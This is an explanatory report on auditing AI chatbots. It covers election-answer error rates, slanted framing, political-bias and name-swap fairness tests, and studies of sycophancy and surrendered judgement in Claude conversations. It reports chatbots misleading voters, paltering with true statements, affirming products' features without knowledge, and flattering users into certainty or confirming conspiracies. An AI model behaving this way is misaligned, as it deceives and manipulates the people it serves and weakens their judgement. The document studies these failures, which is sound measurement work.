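Google says the study has "serious holes" and objects that people rarely search for SimpleQA's questions. That objection is sound for the overall rate. The Decoder's estimate of millions of wrong answers an hour assumes that everyday searches fail as often as hard trivia. Oumi also kept only summaries whose cited passages it could locate, and checked its judge by hand on a small sample, including 25 accurate summaries. These limits affect the rates more than the comparison between rounds, since both rounds used the same method.

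Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search summaries. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of the October answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG did some of its testing through a developer interface. IFPG replied that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results.

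Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of the answers eight models gave about the same elections. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP, which publicised the result, gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Source | Questions | What counted | Rate |
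|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Resembling ChatGPT traffic | Claims with any error | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking without web access | SimpleQA | Wrong answers | 40% |
| EBU and BBC | News | Responses with a significant issue | 45% |
| Oumi | SimpleQA | Claims without support in the cited source | 33% |
| NPR, on IFPG | Voters' questions | Responses with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
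| Infobae, on Forum AI | Elections | Responses with any factual error | Nearly 40% |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking come from the same document. A third, in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, is 1.0% or less on LongFact and on FActScore's questions about notable people. The model's measured error rate is therefore 1%, 4.5% or 40%, depending on the questions, the unit and whether it can search. The meaning of "hallucination" also varies, since OpenAI uses it for false claims and Oumi uses it for claims that the cited source doesn't support, many of which may be true.

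The eightfold gap between the two election audits is harder to explain, because both count answers with errors. Forum AI may have asked harder questions, tested models that write longer answers, or counted small errors that IFPG would have ignored. Without Forum AI's scoring rules, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed. If both groups graded the same few hundred answers, the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from grading. Two assistants can be ranked fairly only if they are asked the same questions on the same days and the same grader scores both.

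### Errors that checkers miss

A claim can be true even when the source cited for it doesn't support it. A checker that searches the open web finds support elsewhere and passes the claim, but a user who follows the link cannot verify it. The EBU and BBC list related faults in a companion toolkit, including invented links and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet. To catch these faults, the checker has to open the cited page and add a second label for whether it supports the claim. The second label also identifies answers that repeat a source's mistake, which call for choosing better sources.

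Outdated facts are difficult because many web pages still state them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that put the same questions to five chatbots every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes the results from 22 questions over ten weeks. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

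FActScore is poorly suited to such cases because, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, it assumes that the information in the source doesn't conflict. A checker needs the date of the answer and has to prefer evidence current on that day. It also has to ask the same question more than once, because several chatbots gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong year on others.

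A figure has false precision when it looks more exact than the evidence allows. Gemini answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. A checker that allows rounding might pass this figure, and one that looks for an exact match might find no source. The specification should therefore state how much rounding to allow and require a calculation for figures the model worked out itself.

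Some claims can't be checked against any source, such as "the council rarely enforces this rule". A checker with only two labels has to mark such a claim false or let it through. OpenAI's test on LongFact and FActScore adds the label "unsure". If one claim in ten is false and another is unsure, the error rate is 10% or 20%, depending on whether the unsure claim is true. Dropping the unsure claim gives 11%, which looks exact but assumes that unsure claims are wrong as often as the others. Publishing the range is more honest, especially when unsure claims outnumber false ones.

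Claim-by-claim checking also misses misleading framing, which requires a different method.

### Weighting errors by consequence

FActScore gives every claim equal importance, so a wrong deadline counts as much as a wrong opening year for the town hall. A weighted error rate corrects this. Let *e* be 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one, and let *w* be the weight for its importance:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

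In the parking answer, giving the deadline a weight of 10 and the other nine claims a weight of 1 raises the error rate from 10% to 53%. If the wrong claim is one of the nine instead, the rate is 5%. Nobody knows the correct weights, however. Giving the deadline a weight of 5 would give an error rate of 36%, so a company could make its product look better by choosing a lower weight.

A few fixed categories, such as OpenAI's major and minor errors, are easier to defend. IFPG's category is more useful for voters because it is defined by what an error could cause. According to NPR, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If this figure refers to the questions about how to vote, where 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, about four in ten of those faulty answers could have had such a result.

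The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the deadline to apply for a postal vote in Pennsylvania as 3 November, a week too late, so a voter who relied on it could have lost the chance to vote by post. If it had given a date a week too early, the voter would only have applied sooner than necessary. A reviewer can account for this by asking what a person who relied on the answer would do differently, and whether they would discover the mistake in time to correct it.

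Reviewers should assign each error to a category before they know which model wrote the answer. The report should give the number of errors in each category alongside any weighted total, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### Web access, newer models and familiar topics

Newer models make fewer errors in their developers' own comparisons. On production-like prompts, gpt-5-thinking's claim error rate was 65% lower than o3's. When it announced GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the model gave 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1, with search on and reasoning at its maximum. The size of these gains in everyday use is less certain, since most people don't run a model at its maximum setting.

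Web access probably helps a lot with facts that are easy to look up. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly without the web, while Google's summaries, which draw on search results, reached 91%. Search may not explain the whole gap, because these are different systems and Oumi could assess only some of the questions.

Search also brings in errors from the pages it finds. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate during the election campaign (UA.News, *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*). After fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the same tools cited the fact-checks. But corrections don't always work. Multiple models gave Full Fact (2026) misinformation about false online claims both before and after it had written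 about them.

Chatbots often respond well to falsehoods that many people have already discussed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. UA.News reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users insisted. The answers in Full Fact's daily tests were also usually right.

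This is good evidence that assistants don't spread falsehoods indiscriminately, but it is weak evidence about their accuracy on local deadlines and recently changed rules, which far fewer pages cover. An auditor should therefore report error rates for well-covered and obscure topics separately, and weight them by how often people ask about each. Suppose 95% of questions concern well-covered topics and assistants get 1% of those wrong, while the rest concern obscure topics and they get 20% of those wrong. The overall error rate is just under 2%, and a test that used only well-covered topics would miss more than half of the errors.

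## Detecting slanted or suggestive framing

The bus lane summary that favours shopkeepers misleads through selection, but a writer can also slant true statements in other ways.

| Device | Example in which every statement could be true |
|---|---|
| Selection | Three paragraphs describe shopkeepers who expect to lose trade. |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a trial on the next street that did not reduce takings. |
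| Loaded wording | The council is "pushing through" a plan that it has approved by the usual vote. |
| Uneven hedging | The lane "will cost £2 million" and "might, some studies suggest, shorten journeys". |
| Choice of sources | Every quotation comes from the traders' association. |

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. In their example, an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. They also look for "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and found them to be the most common fault in their political tests.

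A judge has to know what is missing to detect an omission. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, and some scenarios give the assistant information that the user doesn't have. A judge who also has that information can check what the assistant left out, which is rarely possible with ordinary chat logs.

The paper also proposes a Bullshit Index, which measures how far a model's claims depend on what it treats as true. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a statement when asked directly, and let *y* be 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the opposite. With *r* as the correlation between the two,

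$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

A score near 1 means that the model's claims don't depend on its own estimates. The index is useful for studying false claims but can't detect paltering, because an assistant that made only claims it estimated to be true could score near 0 while leaving out every risk.

In tests on two small Llama models, Liang and colleagues report that paltering became more frequent and more harmful after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The paper's most striking figures are for outright claims rather than paltering. When a model had no information about whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, its answer was yes 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% after.

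People barely agree on which answers contain these faults when they judge each answer on its own. In the paper's human studies, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.03 to 0.18. The LLM judge matched the human majority on 70% to 90% of cases, and on every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. It is therefore reliable on the obvious cases, but many of the others have no settled answer. Judging which of two texts is more slanted is usually easier than judging whether one text is slanted, so most framing tests compare answers.

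### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether an assistant describes the bus lane differently to voters of different parties.

1. **Write the prompts.** The first reads "I vote Conservative. Summarise this plan in 150 words", and the second replaces "Conservative" with "Labour". Both include the same council document.
2. **Generate the answers.** The team collects 100 answers to each prompt and pairs them at random.
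3. **Hide the difference.** A program removes any mention of the user's vote, so that the judge can't tell which prompt produced which answer.
4. **Judge each pair.** The judge says which summary is less favourable to the lane, or that neither is. It sees each pair in both orders, and the team records "neither" if its verdict changes.
5. **Calculate the score.** The Conservative voter gets the less favourable summary in 34 pairs, the Labour voter in 16, and neither in 50.

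$$\text{net difference} = \frac{34 - 16}{100} = 18 \text{ percentage points}$$

The subtraction matters because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The two summaries differ in half of the pairs, but random variation should favour each voter about equally often. Only the surplus suggests that the user's vote affected the summaries. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 31 points. The team would need many more documents before drawing any conclusions about politics in general.

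The test would also miss a lopsided summary if the assistant gave the same one to both voters, because the score would be zero. To catch this, the team has to swap something other than the user, such as the position the prompt asks the model to defend, or compare the answer with an outside text.

### Swapping the user's name

Some chatbots store the user's name, which can affect their answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated answers as if the user had a different name. It used only first messages because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and 66 common tasks, across millions of conversations. A language model compared the answers, so few people had to read private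 chats.

One public prompt shows why the number of prompts matters. A user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT chose between the two meanings at different rates for users named Ashley and Anthony, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity. To measure harmful stereotypes, they subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that reinforced it, as in the bus lane test. The rate for gender was below 0.1% over random English prompts, but that average hides wide variation by task. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, the rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story.

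The judge's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with human ratings. The results for race deserve less confidence because the correlation was weaker and the judge also flagged some general differences between answers that human raters did not find. Swapping names also misses any bias that comes from how people write or what they ask about.

Across four models and tasks, gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. Liang and colleagues found that this training increased paltering (misleading with true statements) in their models. The two results are compatible because the effect of training depends on which answers it rewards.

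### Covert bias in hiring dialogues

Toxicity filters can miss bias against people the user is discussing. In *They are uncultured* (2024), Dammu, Jung and colleagues asked eight models to continue a conversation between two coworkers about a job applicant. The opening lines mentioned the applicant's race or caste. The study covered four occupations and generated 30 conversations for each combination, for a total of 1,920 dialogues.

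The researchers replaced a single toxicity score with seven written definitions drawn mostly from social science. One covers suggestions that a group is incompetent, and another covers a reduced chance of getting a job. In one dialogue, a colleague says the team is mostly white and the applicant might have trouble communicating with them. The remark contains no slur but could keep the applicant from being hired. Seven of the eight models produced dialogues with such content, and the toxicity scorers Perspective and Detoxify detected it poorly.

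GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues, matching expert labels 76% to 93% of the time depending on the definition. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team tried 31 versions of the instructions on the same 100 dialogues and kept the best. Some of the harm in the dialogues was also overt, such as a colleague refusing to hire Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study's definitions are now more useful than its rates.

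### Measuring political slant

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that varies the political position in a request rather than the user making it. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks the model to argue for Democratic healthcare policies and the other for Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the model answers both with similar depth, engagement and evidence. It separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

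Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have replaced these, but scores of this kind still don't show which side the failures favour. If 95% of pairs pass, about 68 are uneven. Those could favour the left and right equally, which would suggest carelessness, or all favour one side, which would be a slant. A team should therefore publish the direction of the failures as well as their number.

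An average can also hide slanted hedging. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers. It could have done so in 46% of answers on each side, or in 80% of conservative answers and 12% of liberal ones. In the second case, it would be qualifying conservative arguments far more often than liberal ones.

A Claude judge may favor Claude's own answers, a problem known as self-preference. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude judge on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, but agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request. Part of Llama 4's low score therefore depends on whether evasion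 counts as uneven treatment.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of each question that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
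- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

Scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than those for earlier models. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

OpenAI also applied the judge to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 2% were political, the rate among those could be as high as 0.5%. OpenAI does not report the judge's recall, so the true rate could be higher.

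*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that the Washington Post asked several chatbots about controversial political matters and found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because a slant that is common in answers to controversial questions can still be very rare across all traffic. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed a Forum AI test on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but it's impossible to tell from this combined figure how many answers were slanted.

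Simpler methods detect fewer kinds of slant. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores loaded wording by counting phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress. The scores correlated only modestly with seven other measures. Phrase counts can't detect omissions, and they may include quotations from the other side as loaded wording.

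Researchers can also give models the same surveys they give voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed 41 models on the same scale as 60,000 American survey respondents, and every model fell on the Democratic side. The models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges, so the choice of comparison group affects the result. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover little of what people ask a chatbot. A model could give liberal answers to a survey and still write a fair summary of a bus lane plan.

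Researchers can also ask people of different parties to rate the same answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. The result is more convincing because Democrats, who had less reason to complain, agreed. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral led more users to trust their answers.

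### Which sources an answer relies on

OpenAI's evaluation leaves out web search, where a chatbot can produce a slanted answer by accurately summarising a slanted source. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a network of 37 websites, apparently run by one operator, that mostly promoted Democrats before the American midterm elections. Ten posed as local news outlets. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT cited the Beacon in an answer to NPR stating that this candidate had the "most detailed published affordability plan" in his race.

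NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions about ten congressional races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and 17 of those cited a supposed local news outlet. Gemini and Google search never cited it, though Gemini declined to answer seven questions. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates whom the network covered, it cited the network every time. Few reliable sources write about such candidates, so a chatbot is more likely to cite unreliable ones.

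This is good evidence that the products differ, but it doesn't show how often voters see these websites. NPR chose races that the network covered and asked each question once. Even for questions like these, Gemini's true citation rate could be as high as about 10%, given no citations in 30 answers.

Claim-by-claim checking would probably miss the problem, because the articles support their claims with links to voting records and mainstream news. A better test is to record every website an answer cites, find out who runs it and whether it covers more than one candidate, and compare the sources cited for each side.

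A model can choose sources unevenly without preferring one side. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found models are more likely to reproduce a party's account coherently when the party frames an issue the same way in its campaign material, official records and media coverage. According to the study, Democratic arguments were "fragmented" and models did not consistently assemble them into one account. To separate this effect from the model's own preference, an auditor could give the model a fixed and balanced set of documents. Any remaining slant must come from the model or the prompt.

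### Whether accurate summaries shift opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether framing affects readers when the facts are accurate. They recruited 1,912 people, matched to the American population on several characteristics, and published their plan before starting. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

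The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of four versions of the summaries. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers instructed it only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. After each summary, readers answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

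| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* divides the difference by the typical spread of opinions. All three differences were statistically significant. The default effect is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one point in the liberal direction, but it is about half as large as the effect of deliberate liberal framing. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the change, because both averages lie near the midpoint between those two stances.

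The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default version had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each. This is hard to reconcile with the default version's effect on all readers together, which has to come from some of them. The most likely explanation is that the effect is small and the study could detect it only with everyone combined, so it is less certain than the effect of the liberal version.

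The comparison with Wikipedia also limits the conclusion. GPT-4o's summaries left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia could itself lean either way, and the texts may have differed in clarity or detail. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people remembered more facts about historical events after reading AI summaries than after reading Wikipedia. An AI summary can therefore inform readers better and still influence their opinions.

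Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests, in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions. But they tested readers on only two events and one model from 2024, and they measured opinions immediately after reading. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*, the modest effects "could compound" in people who often use chatbots for facts. That is possible, but people might also forget the summaries within days, and this experiment can't show which happens.

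### What counts as neutral

Each of these tests relies on some idea of an unslanted answer. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and much of the disagreement comes from three standards that can conflict.

Equal treatment requires a model to give opposing sides the same effort and space. Balance of evidence requires it to give each claim the weight the evidence supports. Perceived fairness requires people on different sides to find the answer fair.

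Suppose a resident asks whether a bus lane will hurt local shops, and nine of the ten good studies on this question found no loss of sales. An answer with one paragraph for each side passes on equal treatment but fails on balance of evidence, because it makes the research look evenly divided. Reporting that nine of the ten studies found no loss would fix that, but the answer would then fail on equal treatment. It could also fail on perceived fairness, since shopkeepers might consider it biased even if bus passengers consider it fair.

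Equal treatment works best for questions of value, such as whether faster buses are worth the loss of parking spaces, because evidence alone can't settle them. It also suits requests for the best case for one side, which make up much of Anthropic's test. For factual questions, the balance of evidence is the better standard. Anthropic draws a similar line in its guidelines, which tell Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several viewpoints are legitimate. Someone still has to decide which questions those are, and a biased decision would bias the test.

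An advantage of using perceived fairness is that the developer doesn't make this decision alone. But raters can object only to a slant they notice, and most participants in the experiments with slanted autocomplete suggestions didn't notice it. When a harm is hard to notice, ratings from both sides help find answers that people distrust, but a good rating is weak evidence that an answer is neutral.

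## Detecting harmful agreement and surrendered judgement

Sycophancy favours whoever is using the model, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel can each come away more certain of being right. This is unlike a slanted summary of the bus lane plan, which favours the same side for every reader.

The harm usually takes several messages to develop. Suppose someone writes that their manager left them off an email on purpose, and the assistant replies that this does sound deliberate. The person next asks how to handle a manager who is trying to push them out, and then asks for help with a formal complaint. Each later reply could be sound advice if the manager really is trying to push them out. The mistake is in the premise, which the assistant accepted at the start and nobody examined again.

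Repeated agreement can mislead even a careful person. Someone who treats each confirmation as independent evidence should update their belief like this:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ confirmations} = \text{starting odds} \times L^n$$

Here *L* is how many times more likely the assistant is to agree when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose the user starts 20% sure, which is odds of 1 to 4, and assumes that *L* is 2. Four confirmations multiply the odds by 16, making them 4 to 1, so the user becomes 80% sure. But if the assistant agrees whether or not the belief is true, *L* is actually 1 and the user should still be 20% sure.

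### Agreement with people as well as claims

The simplest tests of sycophancy check whether a model agrees with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader problem it calls social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This can happen even when the model disagrees with the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a reply that they did nothing wrong contradicts them but gives them the reassurance they wanted. A detector that looks only for agreement with stated beliefs would miss that reply.

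Personal questions have no set of correct answers to check against, so Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people. An LLM judge counted how often each model explicitly approved of what the user had done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models' average was 47% higher. This gap appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline. The team also used 2,000 posts in which Reddit users asked whether they were in the wrong and the forum's community had voted that they were. The models said the user was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

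The remaining test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, and the models approved 47% of the time. That figure counts only responses that clearly approved or clearly did not. For a typical model, only 1,432 responses counted, so about 10% of all responses explicitly approved of a harmful action. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold under other definitions, including some that count implicit approval. Even so, anyone who quotes the 47% should explain what it is a percentage of. Several of the same researchers also built ELEPHANT (2026), a benchmark for social sycophancy.

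### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being the person most human readers had found at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a live model set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

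| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The effects hardly changed when the team controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes towards AI, so they don't seem to be confined to unusually impressionable people. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effects.

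The effect on willingness to repair was a third as large when people discussed their own disputes, probably because they knew more about them and had already made up their minds. Studies that rely on imagined situations may therefore exaggerate the harm. Even the live experiment used ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, in which opinions are easier to move. It also measured people's intentions immediately after the chat, and nobody checked whether they apologised. Finally, the comparison was with a model designed not to flatter. That helps a developer choose between two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't show whether people would have been better off asking a friend or nobody.

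### Why training can encourage agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses a preference model, which learns to predict which answer people will choose and scores the assistant's answers during training. People make these choices without seeing the answers' consequences. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, although it had made them less willing to repair a relationship.

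A slight preference for flattery can have a large effect on training. If people choose the flattering answer 55 times out of 100, the preference model may learn to score flattery a little higher every time, and an assistant trained to maximise that score could flatter far more than 55% of the time. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little commercial reason to prevent this, because sycophancy brings people back. Companies still sometimes act, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

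### Surrendered judgement in Claude conversations

These experiments don't show how often people encounter harmful agreement in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for it in 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. In the study, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant could convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

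A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mainly measures the potential for these three distortions. It also rates four amplifying factors, which are not harmful in themselves but could make harm more likely. Anthropic gives these approximate frequencies in its own account of the study:

| Measure | Severe example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
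| Value judgement distortion potential | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the assistant as a master or a god | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | The user has no sense of identity without the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
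| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

The rate of 1 in 1,300 is the same 0.076% whose sensitivity to false positives was calculated earlier. Authority projection is the only measure where severe cases outnumber moderate ones. Its scale may not work as intended, perhaps because a single word such as "Master" is enough for a severe rating.

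The analysis has four stages.

1. **Screening.** Claude Haiku 4.5 removes conversations that have no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user has malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. **Rating.** Claude Opus 4.5 rates each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on the seven measures. If the potential for a distortion is moderate or severe, it also looks for signs that the distortion happened.
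3. **Describing.** Opus 4.5 summarises the relevant behaviour of the user and the assistant.
4. **Grouping.** Clio's clustering method sorts the summaries into groups, and a model describes each group without revealing anyone's conversation.

About 5% of conversations about health, and about 5% of those about society and culture, had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with the 8% for relationships and less than 1% for software development mentioned earlier. The chart in Anthropic's account shows about 9.5% for relationships. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall rates low.

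Most reality distortion potential came from Claude agreeing with users. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. Claude's claims were most often about what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, it treated glances, emojis and the timing of texts as proof that someone was in love with the user. In another, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence of a plot against the user. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation.

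Conversations with potential for the other two distortions were usually stable. Users returned with the same kind of question, such as whether they had been wrong or what to text back, and usually accepted the answer. A detector can find escalation by comparing the beginning of a conversation with its end, but to find steady delegation it has to count the decisions the user hands over.

### Signs that the distortion happened

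The judge found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, signs of actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised value judgement distortion. Some users told Claude that it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, then confronted people or ended relationships. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and later complained to Claude that it didn't sound like them.

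The judge looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the 0.048% and the 0.076% do not imply that nearly two-thirds of severe cases led to harm. *Who's in Charge?* reports 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. The 0.048% is about 720 conversations, or one in ten of those. For action distortion, the judge found the signs in about 270 of 13,172 such conversations, or one in fifty.

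The researchers describe these rates as probable lower bounds. That would be true if the judge produced few false positives, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its labels matched theirs on a handful of real examples, and they argue that a judge prone to false positives would have produced many obvious ones during the search. But if it wrongly flagged just 2% of the 13,172 conversations it checked for actualised action distortion, those errors would account for nearly all 270 cases.

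### How reliable the ratings are

To check the ratings of potential and amplifying factors, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven measures, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a four-level scale a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate", and miss only the severe cases.

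Rating errors of just one severity level can also change the main result. There are about five moderate cases of reality distortion potential for every severe one. If the judge rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half of the reported 0.076%.

Other errors probably make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step removed 11.7% of those the full analysis would have rated as having moderate or severe distortion potential. Opus 4.5 may also have been too lenient because every conversation involved a Claude model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 62% of them. *Who's in Charge?* can't establish whether these omissions outweigh the false alarms, and it warns against treating its rates as precise. The large difference between the rates for relationships and software is more trustworthy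 than any single rate, although emotional conversations may also be harder to judge.

The study also examines each conversation separately, so it could miss someone who starts a new chat for every decision, thirty times a month, if each chat looks unremarkable on its own.

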